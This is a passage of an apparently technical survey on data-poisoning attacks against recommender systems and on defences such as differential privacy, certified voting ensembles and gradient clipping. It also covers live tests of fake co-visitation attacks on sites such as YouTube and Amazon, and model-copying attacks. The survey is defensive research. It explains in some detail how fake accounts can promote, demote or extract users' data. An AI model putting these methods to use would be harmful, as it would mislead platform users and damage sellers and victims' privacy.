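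The simple calculation also understates the protection. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives stronger certificates for DP-SGD, a common way to train neural networks privately. At each training step, DP-SGD takes a random sample of the records, limits how much each one can change the model, and adds noise. The paper's analysis uses the whole trade-off between ε and δ instead of one pair of values. It also treats additions and deletions separately, so for R changes it checks R + 1 combinations.

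The same paper corrects an earlier certificate for DP-SGD, which did not account for how a group's influence grows with the number of changed records. A certificate can therefore be wrong because of a mistake in the analysis, even if no attacker has broken it. The tests used two sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and required training many models. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) instead certifies ordinary training, without added noise, by solving an optimisation problem for the exact worst case.

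### Why noise on users' devices can make poisoning worse

In the guarantees above, the operator collects the true data or controls how noise enters the training. Under local differential privacy, each device adds noise before sending its data, so the operator never holds the true data. Google has used this approach to collect Chrome users' home pages, and Apple has used it to find popular emojis, which it then recommends to users. Local differential privacy protects people from the operator, but it gives fake users more influence than they would have without noise.

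The simplest method is randomised response. Suppose a service asks each device whether its user likes item X. The device sends the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 0.1, it tells the truth only 52.5% of the time. The share of "yes" reports will then be about 47.5% if nobody likes X and 52.5% if everybody does. To recover the real share, the server has to stretch this narrow range back to the full scale from 0% to 100%, so it multiplies differences by

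(e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1)

This factor is about 20 at ε = 0.1 and 2.2 at ε = 1. A fake device can skip the noise and always send "yes", and the server multiplies the effect of that report by the same factor.

In a population of 9,900 genuine users, half of whom like X, and 100 fake ones, the server's estimate of the share who like X is 50.5% on average if the fake devices claim to like X but add noise as instructed. If they always report "yes" instead, the average estimate is 51.1% at ε = 1 and 60% at ε = 0.1, so the attacker gains more when the privacy protection is stronger.

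*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) proves that this flaw affects every accurate protocol in which each device sends one message without further exchanges, not just randomised response. Strong privacy makes each message almost independent of the user's real data, so the server has to react strongly to small changes in the messages to produce an accurate answer. If m of n devices are fake, they can cause an error of roughly m/(εn) even in a yes/no survey. Outlier filters cannot solve this, because the server cannot reliably distinguish manipulated messages from honest messages sent by people with different opinions.

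The problem grows with the size of the catalogue. When a service estimates how often users choose each of d items, the total error can reach roughly (m/n) × √d/ε. For 10,000 items at ε = 1, leaving aside constants and a logarithmic factor, about 1% of fake devices would be enough to make all the estimates worthless. The simplest extension of randomised response, in which each device sends one noisy bit per item, allows about √d times more manipulation (100 times in this example) than the most resistant protocols, which reduce each report to a single bit.

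Cheu and colleagues studied attackers who want to make the estimates as wrong as possible. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, studied promotion. One of the protocols they attacked, OUE, asks each device for a noisy list with one bit per item. Let β be the share of fake users and f the target item's true share among genuine users. The best possible attack on one target raises its estimated share by

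β(2 − f) + 2β / (e^ε − 1)

With 5% fake users, an item that 1% of genuine users chose appears to have been chosen by about 17% of all users at ε = 1. The estimate would have been about 6% if the fake users had claimed to choose the item and then followed the protocol. At ε = 0.1, the best attack produces an estimate of 106%, an impossible value that would expose the attack. An attacker could use fewer fake users to stay hidden.

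Many services need only a list of the most popular items. Cao and colleagues tested a protocol for finding these items on one artificial and two real datasets. With 5% fake users, an attacker could place ten randomly chosen targets among the top 15 items in all three datasets.

They also tested several countermeasures. In an attack on OUE with ten targets, the targets' estimated shares rose by 158 percentage points in total. Rescaling the estimates so that none was negative and they added up to 100% reduced the increase to 46 points, and a detector that looked for unusual patterns in the messages reduced it almost to zero. Against OLH, a protocol that sends a compressed version of each answer, the attack still raised the targets' total share by 43 points with both defences in place.

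These experiments concern popularity counts, not complete recommenders, but the mathematics also covers averages of the updates that devices send in federated learning. A federated recommender that adds noise on each device therefore has the same weakness. Cheu and colleagues suggest checking that each device runs the correct software, or using cryptography that lets the server see only combined results. Either method would prevent fake users from exploiting the noise, though they could still lie about their tastes.

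### A limit that depends on the share of fake users

The bound by Ma and colleagues depends on the number of fake users, regardless of how many genuine ones there are. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) proved a limit for recommenders that depends instead on the share of users who are fake and needs no added noise. It applies to a class of methods they call linear. Training a linear method on two sets of users together gives the average of the models it would learn from each set separately, weighted by the number of users in each set.

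Such a method learns a mixture of an honest model and a fake one. Each time a genuine user rates something, the rating is evidence about which part of the mixture describes that user better. If the fake part predicts badly, the system gives it less weight in later predictions for that user. Yan and Van Roy measured the distortion of the predictions with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If β is the share of fake users and n the number of items the genuine user has rated, the average distortion over those items is at most

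(1/n) × ln(1/(1 − β))

On a scale where ratings run from 0 to 1, the typical change in a prediction (the root of the mean squared change) is then at most

√( ln(1/(1 − β)) / (2n) )

With 10% fake users and 22 ratings from the genuine user, the limit is just under 0.05, so a system that predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time would still be right at least 75% of the time on average. The proof covers attackers who know all the genuine ratings and coordinate their fake ones. It assumes the genuine user's ratings follow the probabilities the model would learn from clean data.

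Promotion is harder to rule out, because the limit is an average over all the items a user rates. Yan and Van Roy say that it guarantees nothing about any particular product. Multiplying the squared limit by n gives the total squared change over all items, which is at most 0.053 with 10% fake users, however many items there are. An attacker who could concentrate all of that change on one item could shift its predicted rating by 0.23, or about 0.9 stars on a five-star scale, which could be enough to promote it.

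User-neighbour methods have no such protection. In Yan and Van Roy's example, attackers control half the accounts and create a fake counterpart for each genuine profile, matching it on every item the genuine user has rated. As a target user adds ratings, the system drops honest and fake neighbours at the same rate. The distortion stays at about 0.24 however many ratings the user provides, while the upper limit on distortion for a linear method with the same share of fake accounts falls to 0.06 after 100 ratings.

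The paper also reports an experiment on Netflix ratings of 500 films, with 4,000 honest users and between 444 and 4,000 fake users who promoted half of the films. A linear method and one that becomes approximately linear with enough data both stayed below the theoretical limit, while a nearest-neighbour method exceeded it by a wide margin. The first two methods also predicted ratings more accurately than the nearest-neighbour method for users with long histories. None of the three was competitive with Netflix's own system. The experiment did not include an attack on a single film.

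### PORE and voting among recommenders

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, built a method that can turn any recommender into one with a proved guarantee. It works as follows:

1. Choose a random subset of users and train a recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Let this recommender suggest one or more items to each user in the subset.
3. Repeat with many other random subsets.
4. Recommend to each user the N items that the recommenders suggested most often.

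A fake user can influence only the recommenders whose subset contains that user. The proof uses the worst-case assumption that the attacker decides all of these recommenders' votes. The remaining recommenders vote exactly as they would have without the attack.

The guarantee for each user is a number r, called the certified intersection size. For a given set of items and at most e fake users, at least r of the items will be among the user's top N recommendations, however the fake users rate items. The set can be the list the user would have received without an attack, or the items the user rated but the researchers held back from training. In the second case, r/N is a lower limit on the user's precision, which is the share of recommended items that are in the held-back set. The certified precision is the average of this limit over all genuine users.

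For MovieLens 100K, which has 943 users, Jia and colleagues used subsets of 200 users, one suggestion per recommender and final lists of ten films. A single fake user appears in about 21% of the subsets. With five fake users, only about 30% of the subsets contain none.

Certified precision falls as the number of fake users grows, and the theorem shows how fast it must fall. Suppose the clean recommenders cast a share c of a user's votes. To protect r films, the votes for each of them have to exceed what the attacker could give to each of the 11 − r other films needed to push one of them off the list. In the best case, the clean votes are divided equally among the r films, which requires

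c/r > (1 − c)/(11 − r), or r < 11c

The table applies this condition to the MovieLens setting. The last column is the highest certified precision that any user could have.

| Fake users | Subsets without a fake user | Highest possible r | Highest possible certified precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 8 | 80% |
| 2 | 62% | 6 | 60% |
| 3 | 49% | 5 | 50% |
| 5 | 30% | 3 | 30% |
| 10 | 9% | 1 | 10% |
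| 11 | 7% | 0 | 0% |

Actual values are lower, because the clean recommenders rarely agree that closely and many of their suggestions are not among the held-back films. Even without an attack, average precision in a similar setting was only about 33%. In this setting the guarantee disappears at 11 fake users, just over 1% of all accounts.

With smaller subsets, the guarantee holds against more fake users because each one enters fewer subsets, but each recommender has less data to learn from. Jia and colleagues found that larger subsets gave higher certified precision against very few fake users, but that precision fell faster as the number of fake users grew. A related method, Deep Partition Aggregation, puts each record into exactly one subset, so one fake user can affect only one vote. With 100 subsets, however, each recommender for MovieLens 100K would learn from just nine people. PORE's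 overlapping subsets give each recommender more data, but they also let each fake user affect more votes.

#### What the guarantee costs

Voting did little harm to the recommendations. Without an attack, a single recommender based on item neighbours had a precision of 33.1% on MovieLens 100K, compared with 33.3% for the ensemble. On the larger MovieLens 1M, the figures were 27.0% and 26.3%.

Computation is a bigger obstacle. There are far too many possible subsets to train a recommender on each, so PORE trains recommenders on a random sample of them and estimates the vote shares. Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 recommenders to make these estimates precise enough for a strong guarantee. They allowed a 0.1% chance that the stated r was too high for even one user. On MovieLens 10M, which has ten million ratings, they trained only 1,000 because each recommender took longer to train. Far fewer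 recommenders are enough to make good recommendations, so most of the computation goes into certifying them.

The operator also needs clean data to calculate r. If fake users are already present, some of the votes for a film may be theirs, and the calculation counts those votes as honest. Jia and colleagues suggest that the clean ratings could be a sample from the same kind of users. An operator without trusted users can still run the voting system, but cannot say how strong its guarantee is. The guarantee also covers only added accounts. It does not cover an attacker who hijacks genuine accounts, because the proof assumes that the rows for those accounts stay fixed.

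#### Why promotion is still possible

PORE protects only against untargeted attacks. A seller who wants to promote one item needs only one place on each list. If r is 8, eight good films are certain to stay, but the attacker's film could take one of the other two places. This could happen on every user's list, giving a hit ratio of 100%, without violating the guarantee.

For MovieLens 100K, PORE's proof cannot rule out that a single fake user places the target in everyone's top ten. In the worst case that the proof allows, that user controls 21% of the votes and gives them all to the target, while the tenth film on a clean list can have at most a tenth of the clean votes, or about 8% of the total. The real danger is much smaller, because one fake profile among 200 would seldom dictate a recommender's first choice for every user. To prove this, researchers would have to use what they know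 about how a particular recommender learns, which PORE leaves out so that it can work with any recommender.

Jia and colleagues leave promotion as an open problem. A suitable guarantee would limit the number of genuine users who see the target item. They also propose limiting how many items each fake user can rate. The current proof allows every fake user to rate all 1,682 films, although an operator would easily notice such an account.

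### Attackers who adapt while the system learns

PORE and the bound by Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies all the fake data before training begins. A live service keeps learning, so an attacker can watch the recommendations change and choose the next fake ratings accordingly. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, describe what they believe is the first general method for certifying robustness against this kind of attacker. Earlier research had found that attackers who adapt can be much more powerful than those who act once.

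In their model, the system updates itself after each new piece of data. With a fixed probability β, the attacker supplies that piece, after seeing everything the system has done so far. The attacker wants the highest average gain over the long run. Let θ be the current state of the system, θ′ its state after the next update, and z the attacker's data. For any function λ, Bose and colleagues proved that the long-run average gain is at most

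the maximum, over all θ and all permitted z, of: average of λ(θ′) + gain(θ) − λ(θ)

The difference between λ(θ′) and λ(θ) averages to zero over a long period, so adding it doesn't change the attacker's long-run gain. Any λ therefore gives a valid limit on that gain, and choosing λ well makes the limit tight.

A running average of one film's ratings is a simple example. After each rating z, the system replaces its average θ with (1 − η)θ + ηz, where η is a small step such as 0.01. The attacker's gain is θ. If λ(θ) is θ/η, every θ in the formula cancels, and the upper limit is (1 − β) times the genuine mean plus β times the highest permitted rating. For a film with a genuine mean of 2 stars and 1% fake ratings (β = 0.01), the long-run average cannot exceed 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 5, or 2.03 stars, however the attacker reacts.

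Finding a good λ is much harder for more complicated systems. Bose and colleagues worked out limits for estimating an average and for a simple two-group classifier. They also used these limits to choose how much noise or regularisation (a penalty on extreme values) would balance accuracy against robustness. They did not apply the method to recommenders, in which each user's vector depends on many items' vectors and vice versa.

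Assuming a fixed probability is also optimistic, because an attacker with 250 accounts can hold them back for months and then use them all in one evening. For an obscure film, almost every rating that evening would be fake, even if less than 1% of the year's ratings were. The limit on the long-run average would still hold, but the film could spend several days near the top of people's lists.

Differential privacy can cover repeated training, but the guarantee weakens with each run. When the operator retrains on data that includes people's reactions to earlier recommendations, a fake user affects the new model both directly and through those reactions. Under the standard rule for combining private computations, the ε values of successive runs add up. Ten runs at ε = 0.1 give a total of 1, and at that level three fake users could multiply the attacker's gain by more than ten. More careful accounting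 can reduce the total, but a service that retrains every day would need either a very small ε for each run or a limit on how long it uses each account's data.

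## Experiments with differentially private recommenders

Differential privacy gives a meaningful limit on the effect of dozens of fake users only if ε is around 0.01, and an operator will accept that setting only if the recommendations stay useful, which depends partly on where the noise is added. Friedman, Berkovsky and Kaafar (2016) identified three places to add noise in matrix factorisation: the ratings before training, the calculations during training, and the finished vectors. In *Differential privacy in collaborative filtering recommender systems*, Müllner, Lex and colleagues (2023) reviewed 26 papers and found none that added noise only to the finished model.

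### Noisy averages and covariances

Mironov and McSherry (2009), in *Differentially Private Recommender Systems*, adapted leading methods from the Netflix Prize. They separated the part of each method that learns from everyone, which needs noise, from the part that applies the result to one person:

1. For each film, add up the ratings and count them, add random noise to both numbers, and divide to get a noisy average.
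2. Subtract the film's average and the user's own average from each rating, and clamp the result to a narrow range, such as −1 to +1.
3. For each pair of films, multiply each user's two clamped ratings, add up the products over all users, and add noise. This gives a noisy covariance matrix, which records which films the same people tend to like.
4. Run an ordinary neighbour or factorisation method on the noisy matrix, using the person's own ratings without noise.

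The last step needs no further noise because a calculation on data that are already private cannot reveal more about other users.

Noise distorts a film's average rating most when the film has few ratings. If noise typically changes a film's total by five stars, the average is off by one star for a film with five ratings and by 0.001 stars for a film with 5,000. Mironov and McSherry stabilised the averages by giving every film some imaginary ratings at the overall mean, which also weakens an attack. Suppose five genuine users give a film 2 stars and two fake users give it 5. The plain average rises from 2 to 2.86. With ten imaginary ratings of 3.6, it rises only from 3.07 to 3.29. The drawback is that the film's average is above 3 even before the attack, although every genuine user gave it 2.

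Clamping works in a similar way. A fake user who rates both the target and a well-loved film two stars above average would normally add 4 to that pair's total, but adds only 1 if the operator clamps ratings to within one star of the average. A genuine user who rates both films one star above average adds 1 with or without clamping.

The amount of noise depends on the unit the operator protects. A single rating changes one film's total, while a user with 100 ratings affects 100 totals and the statistics for 4,950 pairs of films. Protecting whole users therefore requires much more noise, or a cap on how much of each user's data counts.

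### Private matrix factorisation

Chien, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Private Alternating Least Squares*, used such a cap to build a factorisation method with user-level privacy. Training alternates between users and items. In the user step, each person's vector comes from that person's own ratings and the current item vectors, without noise, and the system shortens any vector above a maximum length. In the item step, the system picks at most k of each user's ratings at random and calculates

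q_j = (λI + Σ p_u p_uᵀ + noise)⁻¹ × (Σ r_uj p_u + noise)

Here r_uj is user u's rating of item j, and the other symbols have their usual meanings in matrix factorisation. Because the system limits both the ratings and the length of the vectors, each rating's contribution has a known maximum, and the system sets the noise in proportion to it.

In the earlier example, where λ and every user's vector were 1, one extra star from a fake user moved an item with nine ratings by 0.1 stars and an item with 999 ratings by 0.001. If we ignore the noise in the first bracket and the noise in the second is typically 10, the noise moves the two items by about 1 star and 0.01 stars. For both items, this is about the same as the effect of ten fake users each adding one star, so the noise hides a small attack but not one with a hundred accounts.

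The cap on ratings weakens long fake profiles. Lam and Riedl's fake users rated 3,404 films each. If the cap k were 50, each rating would have about a 1.5% chance of counting in a given round. An attacker can avoid this by rating 50 films or fewer.

On ten million MovieLens ratings, the method needed only 23% of the users to match the error of the best earlier private method. With all the users, its error was at least 7% lower. On 20 million MovieLens ratings, Chien and colleagues describe its recommendations as competitive with those of the non-private version at a modest privacy loss. They also proved that, for a fixed catalogue and error, the number of users the method needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε when ε is small, so cutting ε to a tenth requires about ten times as many users.

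Items with few ratings remain the weak point of differentially private recommenders. *Multi-Task Differential Privacy Under Distribution Skew* (Krichene, Jain and colleagues, 2023) improved accuracy by changing how each user's privacy budget is divided among items, since some have far less data than others. The user-level guarantee stays the same. But if the division favours rarely rated items, a fake user can use the larger share to target an obscure item, so an operator should test the method against promotion attacks before relying on it as a defence.

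### Fake users against a private recommender

Wadhwa, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) tested the defence in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Differentially Private Recommender Systems* by simulating common shilling attacks on real-world data. They compared the predictions of ordinary matrix factorisation with those of a differentially private version. *Robustness analysis of privacy-preserving model-based recommendation schemes* (2014) had earlier raised the concern that recommenders designed to protect privacy might be open to fake profiles.

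Four of the five members of Wadhwa's team are also inventors on a patent application, *Methods and Apparatuses for Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Recommender Systems* (Korpeoglu, Shahrasbi and colleagues). It describes a private model for an online marketplace that is more likely than an ordinary model to recommend the same item after an attack as before it. The application shows commercial interest, but not that any shop uses the system. Walmart owns a related patent by the same nine inventors on detecting attacks on advertising systems (Achan, Sharma and colleagues, 2023).

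Stability alone is a poor measure of this defence, because a recommender that ignored all ratings would never change its recommendations after an attack but would be useless. A fair test has to report accuracy alongside prediction shift, and ideally include an ordinary model with a stronger penalty on large vectors, set so that it loses the same amount of accuracy.

The average prediction shift can also miss the effect of noise, which makes the result of an attack uncertain but is as likely to lower a prediction as to raise it. In the example above, a fake user's extra star raises the predicted rating of the item with nine ratings by 0.1 on average, with or without noise. Clipping reduces the fake user's influence, so if a private recommender shows a smaller average shift, clipping may be the main reason.

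### Clipping without noise

Outside recommendation, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) have separated the effects of clipping and noise. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, they trained classifiers with DP-SGD, varying the clipping limit and the noise independently. They tested targeted attacks, in which the attacker plants records to make the model misclassify one chosen example. One dataset contained customers' purchase records, which the model sorted into 100 types of shopper.

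The table gives the attacker's success rate, with the share of the model's accuracy that the defence cost in brackets.

| Attack | Data | No defence | Clipping alone | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planted record | Purchases | 47% | 9% (under 10%) | 9% (under 10%) |
| One planted image | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 21% (48%) | 21% (15%) |
| Several planted records | Purchases | 100% | About 95% or more (1%) | 7% (75%) |

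Against a single planted record, clipping provided almost all the protection. It could not stop an attacker with several records, because many small pushes in the same direction add up. Tightening the clipping limit from the loosest setting to the tightest raised the average number of records the attacker needed from 1.08 to 5.43. Adding enough noise to stop this attack cut the model's accuracy by three-quarters.

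Hong and colleagues also tested attacks meant to make the whole model worse. When they added wrongly labelled images equal to 40% of the clean data, an undefended model lost 2.8% of its accuracy, and one with clipping lost 1.1%. Adding noise as well as clipping made the result worse. Neither clipping nor added noise helped against a stronger attack, and one clipping limit increased the loss from 17.8% to 21.7%. That attack used 4,320 planted images, of which only three were distinct. Hong and colleagues call this unrealistic, but using many near-identical fake profiles is a familiar way to attack a recommender, though it is easy to detect.

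Clipping reduced damage even at settings where the privacy guarantee was trivial. A private recommender may therefore resist poisoning better than its ε implies, and an operator who cares only about poisoning could clip users' contributions without adding noise. This would make attacks harder but would not give a proven limit on the damage. It would also do little to protect an item with five genuine ratings and 50 fake ones, because clipping limits the influence of each rating but not the number of ratings.

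### What the noise costs

*The Impact of Differential Privacy on Recommendation Accuracy and Popularity Bias* (Müllner, Lex and colleagues, 2024) added noise to the training data of three recommenders for films, music and groceries. It applied randomised response to each positive signal, such as a like, and to an equal number of items the user had not liked, which removes some likes and adds some false ones. The share of the resulting likes that are false is under 1% at ε = 5, about 27% at ε = 1 and about 47% at ε = 0.1.

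At ε = 0.1, more than 99.99% of users received a different top-ten list. On average, the new list shared between less than one and about three items with the original, depending on the model and dataset. Some of this change may come from randomness in training, which can produce different lists from the same data. But accuracy also fell substantially, especially at small values of ε.

The noise also pushed recommendations towards popular items, particularly for people who prefer unpopular ones. A few false or missing likes can obscure who likes a little-known item, while a best-seller has enough genuine likes to still be recommended. This makes it harder for attackers to promote little-known items, but also harder for honest sellers to promote new products.

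*Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (Parsarad and Wagner, 2025) compared this kind of noise with DP-SGD on MovieLens 1M and Yelp. A neural recommender trained with DP-SGD lost less than 10% of its ranking quality at ε ≈ 1. Two factorisation models lost more, and the largest loss was in an autoencoder, a network that compresses each user's history and then reconstructs it.

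Parsarad and Wagner's results on popularity differ from Müllner's. Noise in the training data left the preference for popular items close to its original level, and strong noise in DP-SGD often reversed it. They attribute the reversal to lost accuracy, because a model that barely distinguishes popular items from obscure ones recommends both more evenly. If the lists were random, each of the 3,258 films in their MovieLens data would appear in 0.31% of top-ten lists. Many targets in the attack simulations started at only 0.15% to 0.25%, so heavy noise can promote an obscure item without any attacker.

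The 10% figure also overstates how well a useful recommender can resist fake users. Parsarad and Wagner clipped each training example separately, and in most of their models an example is one interaction, not one user. The average Yelp user contributed about 14 training interactions. At ε = 1 per interaction, a fake user with 14 interactions could multiply an attacker's gain by up to e^14, or about 1.2 million. The autoencoder processes a user's whole history at once, so its clipping probably did cover whole users. This may be one reason it lost so much accuracy.

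#### Savings that weaken the defence

Many researchers reduce the accuracy loss by protecting less of the data. *Meta-Learning and Targeted Differential Privacy to Improve the Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Recommendations* (2026) describes a method that adds noise only to the part of each user's history most likely to reveal a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and trains on the rest unchanged. This is sensible for privacy but incomplete as a defence against poisoning, because a fake user's rating of the target item may fall in the unprotected part, where its influence is not limited.

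The 2023 review describes similar compromises. One neighbour-based method protects only the users whose data the system reuses for many recommendations. Another adds noise only to the non-zero parts of each model update, which reduces communication but loses the formal guarantee. Other methods keep the guarantee, such as adding more noise early in training and less near the end, when the model is making fine adjustments. Shortening users' histories also protects privacy, but Parsarad and Wagner cite research in which it made recommenders more vulnerable to poisoning.

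Nineteen of the 26 papers in the review used film ratings. Shops and news services have larger catalogues and fewer interactions per item, and noise does the most harm under these conditions.

### Fake users who steal private data

Poisoning can also make recommendations more likely to reveal genuine users' behaviour. Calandrino and colleagues (2011) did this with fake users, as Müllner and colleagues recount. If a system bases each user's recommendations on five neighbours, an attacker who knows a few of the victim's public ratings can create five fake users with exactly those ratings. Each fake user's neighbours are then the other four and the victim, so any item outside those ratings that the system recommends to a fake user must come from the victim's history.

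Seira Hidano and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to matrix factorisation. In their attack, fake users submit ratings that link a harmless decoy item to a sensitive one. If the decoy then appears among the victim's recommendations, the attacker can infer that the victim has probably interacted with the sensitive item.

User-level differential privacy works well against the neighbour attack. At ε = 1, the victim's data can change the probability of any recommendation to the fake users by a factor of at most 2.7, apart from δ. Creating more fake users does not raise this limit, because the victim is still only one user. In a promotion attack, however, each additional fake account multiplies the limit by another 2.7, so an ε that is reasonable for privacy can provide very little protection against poisoning.

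The decoy attack is harder to prevent because the attacker looks at the victim's own recommendations, which depend on the victim's data by design. Differential privacy can only limit how strongly the fake users tie the decoy to the sensitive item, and that limit weakens with each fake account added.

### Whether a useful recommender can have a small enough ε

The table shows the most by which fake users could multiply the target's hit ratio on MovieLens 1M, assuming user-level privacy and ignoring δ.

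| ε | 3 fake accounts (0.05%) | 60 fake accounts (1%) | 300 fake accounts (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | No practical limit | No practical limit |
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 403 | No practical limit |
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 1.8 | 20 |

The best results at ε ≈ 1 come from a model that protected only single interactions. Even with user-level privacy, an ε of 1 would allow three accounts to achieve a twentyfold gain. An ε of 0.01 would restrain 60 accounts, but it would not rule out the neural attack, in which about 300 accounts raised the hit ratio from 0.17% to 0.99%, because the limit for that many accounts is 3.4%. On datasets of this size, the ε values known to keep recommendations useful are therefore too large for the proved limit to matter against realistic attacks.

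By the scaling that Chien and colleagues proved, a platform with the same catalogue and 100 times as many users could reduce ε from 1 to 0.01 at about the same error. An attacker with 60 accounts could then multiply the hit ratio by at most 1.8. But an attacker who controlled 1% of all users would now have 6,000 accounts, and the exponent would again be 60, as on the smaller service at ε = 1. The larger platform is therefore safer only if attackers cannot increase their accounts in proportion to its users.

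## Poisoning observed on live platforms

A fake play, view or rating on a live service can raise a public counter (such as a song's play count), trigger a payment (such as a royalty), or enter a recommender's training data. Only the last of these is data poisoning. Services may filter fake activity separately for each use, so a fake play may be excluded from the counter but not from the training data, or the reverse.

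An inflated counter can also affect the recommender indirectly, if it persuades genuine people to listen and their plays become training data.

### Tests on five websites

The most direct evidence comes from Yang, Gong and Cai, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (NDSS security conference, 2017). They attacked lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed". A service can build these lists from co-visitations, where somebody views two items in the same browser session. An attacker can add fake co-visitations by viewing two items together many times.

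YouTube's published method at the time scored the similarity of two videos roughly as follows:

similarity = joint views / (views of the first × views of the second)

When the service ranks candidates for video A's list, it divides every score by A's views, so the ranking depends on the share of each candidate's views that were joint with A. Suppose B has 10,000 views, 300 of them joint with A, and C has 600 views, 30 of them joint. C ranks higher, with 5% against B's 3%, although B has ten times as many joint views. A hundred fake joint views would raise C's share to 19% (130 of 700) but B's only to 4% (400 of 10,100). Obscure items are the easiest to push, as in the simulations with ratings. YouTube left out videos below a minimum number of views, so an attacker had to get a new video past that threshold first.

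Yang and colleagues spent about a week estimating information they could not see, then attacked five services for three weeks. On each service, they picked 40 targets at random and tried to promote 20 and demote the other 20. They used a single server, and on four of the services they added 2,400 to 3,000 fake joint views every twelve hours.

| Service | What the list recommends | Result for promoted targets |
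|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Videos | Each appeared in the lists of more than 200 other videos on average |
| eBay | Products | Fewer lists than on YouTube, and a smaller share of attempts succeeded |
| Amazon | Products | Targets entered some lists; the results cover only products whose lists stayed in place |
| Yelp | Restaurants | Each appeared in the lists of more than 20 other restaurants on average |
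| LinkedIn | People | Each appeared in about 15 more lists on average |

On YouTube, more than half of the attempts succeeded, both for promotion and for demotion. Demotion took more fake views because the attacker had to lift several other videos above the target. The videos whose lists now included a promoted target had more than 600,000 views in total, but these were past views, not a measure of how many people saw the target. The researchers chose videos with 500 to 10,000 views, avoiding very popular ones. The study had no comparison group of untouched videos, so some of the changes could be ordinary turnover, though turnover is unlikely to explain why a random video appeared in 200 lists.

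In these tests the attack changed what the service had learned. The lists changed 24 to 48 hours after the fake views, as expected if the service recalculated its data periodically, and anyone who opened the page could see the new lists. Fang and colleagues therefore class co-visitation attacks as poisoning, not as hijacking of one person's history. Xinyu Xing and colleagues had demonstrated hijacking on YouTube, Amazon and Google search in 2013 by planting false entries in a victim's browsing history.

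The attack also affected YouTube's personal recommendations. The researchers created 25 victim accounts and had each watch up to 100 random videos. As they added more fake joint views, the target video appeared in the top ten recommendations for more of these accounts.

Some of the obstacles the researchers met are relevant to defences. eBay strongly favoured views by registered users, so they had to register ten accounts by hand. Amazon replaced a product's view-based list with a purchase-based one once the product had sold about five times within a certain period. The researchers did not attack purchase-based lists because they would have had to buy the products. They also excluded products that lost their view-based lists, so the Amazon results describe only slow sellers. On Yelp, some entries never moved, perhaps because businesses had paid for the position or because the list also used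 reviews.

Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on eBay to its hidden view counts, but the two sites differ in many other ways. Better evidence comes from their simulation with 100,000 artificial items, in which showing view counts only in ranges 2,000 views wide reduced the attack's effect by about 40%.

To limit harm, the researchers kept the attacks small, reported them to the companies and used their own accounts as victims in the personal tests. Their university's ethics rules exempted the study from full review. Even so, real visitors saw the altered lists. The paper discusses risks to services and users but not to the owners of the demoted items, such as sellers on eBay and professionals on LinkedIn.

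The results are also about a decade old. When the paper appeared, Google had already described a deep learning system for YouTube's personal recommendations, and the researchers did not know whether their attack would work on it.

### Copying a recommender from the outside

Later researchers have been more cautious about live systems. In *Reverse Attack* (CCS security conference, 2021), Zhang, Yuan and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows neither the algorithm nor its training data. They collected recommendations from Airbnb, Amazon, NetEase Music and MovieLens, but attacked only recommenders they had trained themselves on nine public datasets.

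They first recorded which items a service recommended next to each other. They then trained a substitute model on these lists to place such items close together, and compared its recommendations for a sample of items with the service's own.

| Source of the lists | Items collected | Share of the top five that the substitute reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, Manhattan | 5,000 | 97% |
| Airbnb, New York City | 10,000 | 93% |
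| Airbnb, United States | 50,000 | 83% |
| NetEase Music | 10,000 | 81% |
| Amazon, books | 50,000 | 78% |
| Amazon, whole site | 50,000 | 75% |
| MovieLens | 5,000 | 73% |

The Amazon sample covered only about 0.014% of the site's products, so an attacker can apparently learn a lot about part of a catalogue without seeing the rest. But the test items came from the same collections as the training data. In Manhattan, the researchers collected 5,000 listings and tested 5,000, so the 97% may mostly reflect lists that were already in the substitute's training data.

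The measure of success for the offline attacks was the share of places in users' top-ten lists that the target items took. The next table gives the results for a matrix factorisation recommender on MovieLens 100K. The last column is for the better of the two attacks by Li and colleagues, in which the attacker knows the algorithm and all the ratings.

| Fake users | Random profiles | Reverse Attack | Attack with full knowledge |
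|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 25.4% | 31.2% |

With about nine fake accounts, the attack without inside knowledge was roughly half as effective as the better-informed one, and with about 47 it was about four-fifths as effective. Attacks built on an unrelated substitute model lose effectiveness when used against another model. Training the substitute on the recommender's own output may avoid much of that loss.

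The offline attacker had an easier task than a real one, though. Zhang and colleagues gave it 100,000 samples of recommendations from each recommender, and on MovieLens 100K these included almost every film. On the live sites, they limited themselves to four requests a minute, and at that rate 100,000 would take more than 17 days. On a site that recommends films according to a person's ratings, each sample also requires an account that has rated something, and that much activity would be conspicuous.

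The researchers had to submit ratings to get recommendations from MovieLens, so some insincere data reached a live recommender, although they did not use it to promote anything. The study shows that outsiders can copy useful information from real services. Whether the resulting fake accounts would pass registration checks and change a real service's model remains untested.

### Fake listeners and real royalties

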